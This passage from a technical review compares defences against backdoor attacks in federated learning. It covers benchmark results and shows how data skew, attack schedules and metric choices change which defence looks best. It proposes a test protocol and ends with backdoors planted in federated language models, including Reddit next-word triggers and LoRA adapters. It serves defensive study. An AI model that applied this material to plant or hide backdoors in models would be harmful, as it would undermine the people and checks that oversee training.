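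The broadest direct comparison comes from FLPoison, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2025. They ran 17 defences and the plain mean against 15 attacks, once with IID data and once with a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.5$. The table gives attack success rates (%), averaged over the seven attacks that involve poisoned data, for clients that trained for several passes between rounds:

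| Defence | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 90.9 | 75.7 | 41.6 | 55.8 |
| FLAME | 6.3 | 40.3 | 21.4 | 20.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 19.0 | 54.6 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Geometric median | 85.6 | 64.5 | 53.4 | 57.6 |
| FLTrust | 21.0 | 13.8 | 45.7 | 45.1 |

Skew does not always weaken backdoors. On MNIST, it lowered the undefended attack's success rate by 15 points, but FLAME then reduced that rate by only 35.4 points, compared with 84.6 without skew. On CIFAR-10, skew strengthened the undefended attacks, while attacks against FLAME and Multi-Krum succeeded about as often as without skew. The effect on CIFAR-10 also depended on local training. When clients sent an update after every local step, skew lowered the attack success rate under plain averaging from 72.2% to 62.0%.

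A stable or falling attack success rate can hide a loss of accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 tests with one local step, Krum's attack success rate barely changed, from 8.2% to 9.4%, but its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 44.6%. On skewed MNIST with longer local training, FoolsGold's attack success rate fell from 76.0% to 35.5%, but its accuracy also fell, from an already poor 42.6% to 24.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also combine accuracy and attack success into one score,

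$$\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + 1 - \mathrm{ASR},$$

which is normally at most 2. The best defences reached about 1.8 on IID data and 1.6 on non-IID data. A score of 1.6 could mean that the model keeps all its accuracy but has a backdoor that works 40% of the time, or that it has no backdoor but has lost 40% of its accuracy. An operator would want to know which.

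The averages have other weaknesses. They include one attack, out of seven, that only flips labels and has no trigger. They also combine attacks that respond to skew in opposite ways. Averaged over the defences on MNIST with one local step, the success rate of BadNets rose from 50.1% to 89.8%, while the distributed attack's fell from 45.1% to 18.4%. Some defences also needed a lower learning rate on non-IID data, so skew was not always the only difference between the IID and non-IID tests. Zhang and colleagues consider the effect of skew on data-poisoning attacks unclear, but they found almost no defence that was robust on non-IID data.

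BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues (July 2025), cannot settle the question because its main comparisons all use skewed data. They do show how much results can change while the skew stays the same.

### Choices that change the result

Skew is hard to compare between papers because researchers use different values of $\alpha$ and follow different conventions for it. Dao and colleagues found studies that used 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The level of skew at which a defence fails also depends on the attack. Ye and colleagues found FLAME effective on CIFAR-10 down to about $\alpha = 0.4$, but *MARS* (2025) reports that FLAME failed even at $\alpha = 0.9$ against 3DFed, an attack that disguises its updates and adds decoys. In that test, FLAME's defence score (higher is better) was 86% at $\alpha = 10$ but only around 30% on the non-IID splits.

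The attack schedule can reverse the ranking of defences. Dao and colleagues tested a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 in two ways. In one, the malicious clients attacked in a single round with greatly enlarged updates. In the other, they sent ordinary-sized updates whenever the server selected them, over 300 rounds. The attack success rates (%) were:

| Rule | One round, enlarged updates | Repeated, ordinary-sized updates |
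|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 99.4 | 58.2 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 |
| Norm clipping | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Trimming and clipping easily deal with enlarged updates, but Krum may select an enlarged update because these updates lie close to each other. Against the repeated attack, Krum is by far the best of the four, and the trimmed mean is worse than no defence. A paper that tested only one attack schedule could therefore recommend Krum or the trimmed mean, depending on which one it tested.

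The effect of the number of attackers is easy to confuse with the effects of other features of an attack. In their November 2026 review of distributed backdoors, Lian and colleagues found that earlier studies had compared several attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, with fewer attackers who used the whole trigger. None had given the same attackers the whole trigger, so the reported advantage could come from splitting the trigger or from using more attackers.

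Lian and colleagues used 875 training runs to separate the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger among them. They kept the clients, their data and the server's selection order the same within each comparison. Adding attackers raised the attack's success rate in every setting they measured, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning. Their main runs all used $\alpha = 0.5$, so they do not measure the effect of skew. But studies of skew also mix several effects together when their IID and non-IID runs differ in learning rate, client size or the attackers' data.

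Differences in attackers' resources may also explain some of the conflicting results for FLTrust. In Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it held the distributed attack's success rate to 6.6%, whereas Ye and colleagues measured more than 92%. Lian and colleagues made four of 100 clients malicious, and each added a trigger to five of the 64 images in a batch. With ten clients per round, about 65% of rounds would contain no attacker. In Ye and colleagues' tests, 30% of participants were malicious and poisoned a fifth of their data.

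Many papers leave out the details needed to spot such differences. Lian and colleagues found that, of 15 papers that use the distributed attack as a test case, four do not report how many clients carry it out, and eight do not say whether the attackers join every round or wait for the server to select them. Results also depend on whether the attackers share one dataset. Dao and colleagues found that two attacks designed to make backdoors last longer worked much better when the attackers shared a dataset, because the malicious updates then pointed in similar directions.

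The number of local training passes can also change a study's conclusion. On small image networks, Lian and colleagues found that the split trigger trailed the whole trigger by up to 56 points when both used the number of passes that suited the whole trigger. When each used its own best setting, the split trigger did slightly better than the whole one. Tuning a defence on IID data and reusing those settings on skewed data could be unfair to the defence in the same way.

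The choice of score can make an unsafe defence look safe. RobustLR, one of the defences in Dao and colleagues' study, reverses the change to a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. With this defence in place against a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, but it had reached 100% at some point. An operator who released the model at the wrong moment would have released a working backdoor. For training without a server, Bouchiha and colleagues report the result for the worst-affected honest client instead of an average.

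Random seeds matter because some attacks either take hold or fail completely, so the average may describe neither outcome. Lian and colleagues used five seeds for each setting. Even if all five agree on the direction of an effect, a two-sided sign test gives

$$p = 2\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625 ,$$

just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Six agreeing seeds would give 0.031.

Some disagreements come from software errors. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for A3FL let poisoned images take values that real images cannot have. When they corrected this, the attack became much weaker. Lian and colleagues had to repeat all their CIFAR-10 defence runs because their first version mishandled the running averages that the network uses to normalise its inputs.

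### A test protocol

A tester can avoid many of these problems with the following steps:

1. *Split the data in several ways.* Use an IID split, Dirichlet splits at two values of $\alpha$, a split with two classes per client and, if possible, a natural split. Publish each client's class counts, so that readers do not have to guess the convention for $\alpha$. Keep the number of clients the same, and keep client sizes the same where the split allows it.
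2. *Vary the attackers.* Test a small and a large share of malicious clients, such as 5% and 20%. Let them use ordinary clients' skewed data in one version and a balanced dataset in another. Record how many take part in each round.
3. *Use different kinds of attack.* Include a fixed trigger, an optimised trigger, a natural feature such as green cars, and an attacker who knows the defence and trains to evade it. Test both a single-round and a repeated attack.
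4. *Tune fairly.* Give every attack and defence the same number of tuning runs on each split, using seeds that do not appear in the final results. Do not tell the defence how many attackers there are.
5. *Make four kinds of run for each seed:* with and without the attack, and with and without the defence. Keep the data, the initial model and the order of client selection the same in all four.
6. *Report more than one score.* Give the average attack success over the last rounds of the attack, the highest value, and the value after 100 rounds without attackers. Report accuracy for each class, and how often the server excluded each honest client.
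7. *Use at least ten seeds.* Report the differences between matching runs as well as the averages.

The run with neither attack nor defence gives the model's normal accuracy and shows how often the trigger produces the attacker's answer by chance. Adding only the defence shows how much it lowers accuracy. In Dao and colleagues' tests without an attack, plain averaging reached 74.8% accuracy, norm clipping 73.3%, the coordinate-wise median 54.1%, RobustLR 27.9% and FoolsGold 10.2%. RobustLR was also the only robust aggregation rule that noticeably reduced the success of the IBA attack, so a table of attack success alone would have made it look like the best choice.

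Per-class accuracy is needed because overall accuracy can hide the loss of whole classes. Under Ye and colleagues' limit of a three-percentage-point drop in overall accuracy, a defence could pass even if accuracy fell to zero on three of 100 equally common classes.

Recording which clients a filter excludes shows whether it is removing the right ones. In Dao and colleagues' test of FLAME against a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the filter caught 11.5% of malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it excluded were malicious. With ten of 100 clients selected per round, this implies that, in rounds with an attacker, FLAME removed almost half of the honest updates and raised the malicious share from about 15% to 23%. The backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time with FLAME and 58.2% with plain averaging.

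To measure how much skew weakens a defence, the tester can compare its effect on the two kinds of data:

$$\Delta = (S_0 - S_D)_{\text{IID}} - (S_0 - S_D)_{\text{non-IID}} .$$

For FLAME in the MNIST comparison above, $\Delta$ is 49 points. The number can mislead on its own. If skew lowers $S_0$ from 90% to 30%, $\Delta$ is 60 points even for a defence that blocks every attack on both splits. The tester should therefore always report $S_0$ and $S_D$ alongside $\Delta$.

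The protocol takes 500 runs for one defence, with five splits, ten seeds and four attacks. Half of these runs have no defence and can be reused as the comparison for other defences. Lian and colleagues ran more than 500, but testing every attacker share, dataset and schedule on every split would multiply the number. A tester with less computing power could vary those three factors on only the IID split and one skewed split.

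### From small image classifiers to language models

Most of these results come from small image classifiers, and they don't always carry over even to another image dataset. In Dao and colleagues' repeated attacks against Krum, an edge-case backdoor succeeded 32.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 96.5% of the time on FEMNIST. All their models had fewer than 20 million parameters, and no client had more than 500 training examples. They acknowledge that they tested no medical or time-series data.

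They also tested two language models on data that differed naturally between users. ALBERT, a small transformer, classified tweets as positive or negative, with each Twitter user as a client. An LSTM, an older type of network, predicted the next word in Reddit comments, with each author as a client. A tenth of the clients were malicious, and these clients poisoned all their examples and enlarged their updates. Attack success stayed above 95% on both tasks, including for 200 rounds after the attack ended. ALBERT's accuracy dropped by more than three percentage points at the start of the attack but gradually recovered.

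Backdoors can therefore survive in language models trained on naturally skewed data. But these tests used plain averaging and had no IID comparison, so they measure $S_0$ for one kind of split, but not the effect of skew or the value of any defence. Language models with billions of parameters may also behave differently from ALBERT. Lian and colleagues list text triggers as an open problem in federated instruction tuning, where clients jointly train a language model to follow instructions.

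In next-word prediction, each word in the vocabulary is a class, so skew should hide an attacker much as it does in the scene example. In the Reddit attack, the model learned to complete a phrase about pasta with "delicious". An honest client who writes about restaurants would also make "delicious" more likely.

When fine-tuning a large model, clients often leave its weights unchanged and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product $AB$ of two small matrices to a layer's weights. Different matrices can give the same product. For instance, if $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, $A = B = 1$ and $A = B = -1$ both give a product of 1, but comparing the numbers directly would make the updates look opposite. Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately, as Zhou and colleagues do for the adapters in their defence, would give a product of 0 instead of 1. Clients that start each round from the same matrices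 are less likely to end up so far apart, but a defence should still compare the products $AB$.

The protocol would also need to change for models that write free text, because per-class accuracy has no direct equivalent for them. A tester could instead report quality separately for each language, topic or group of users. To create skew, the tester could give clients different mixtures of these instead of labels.
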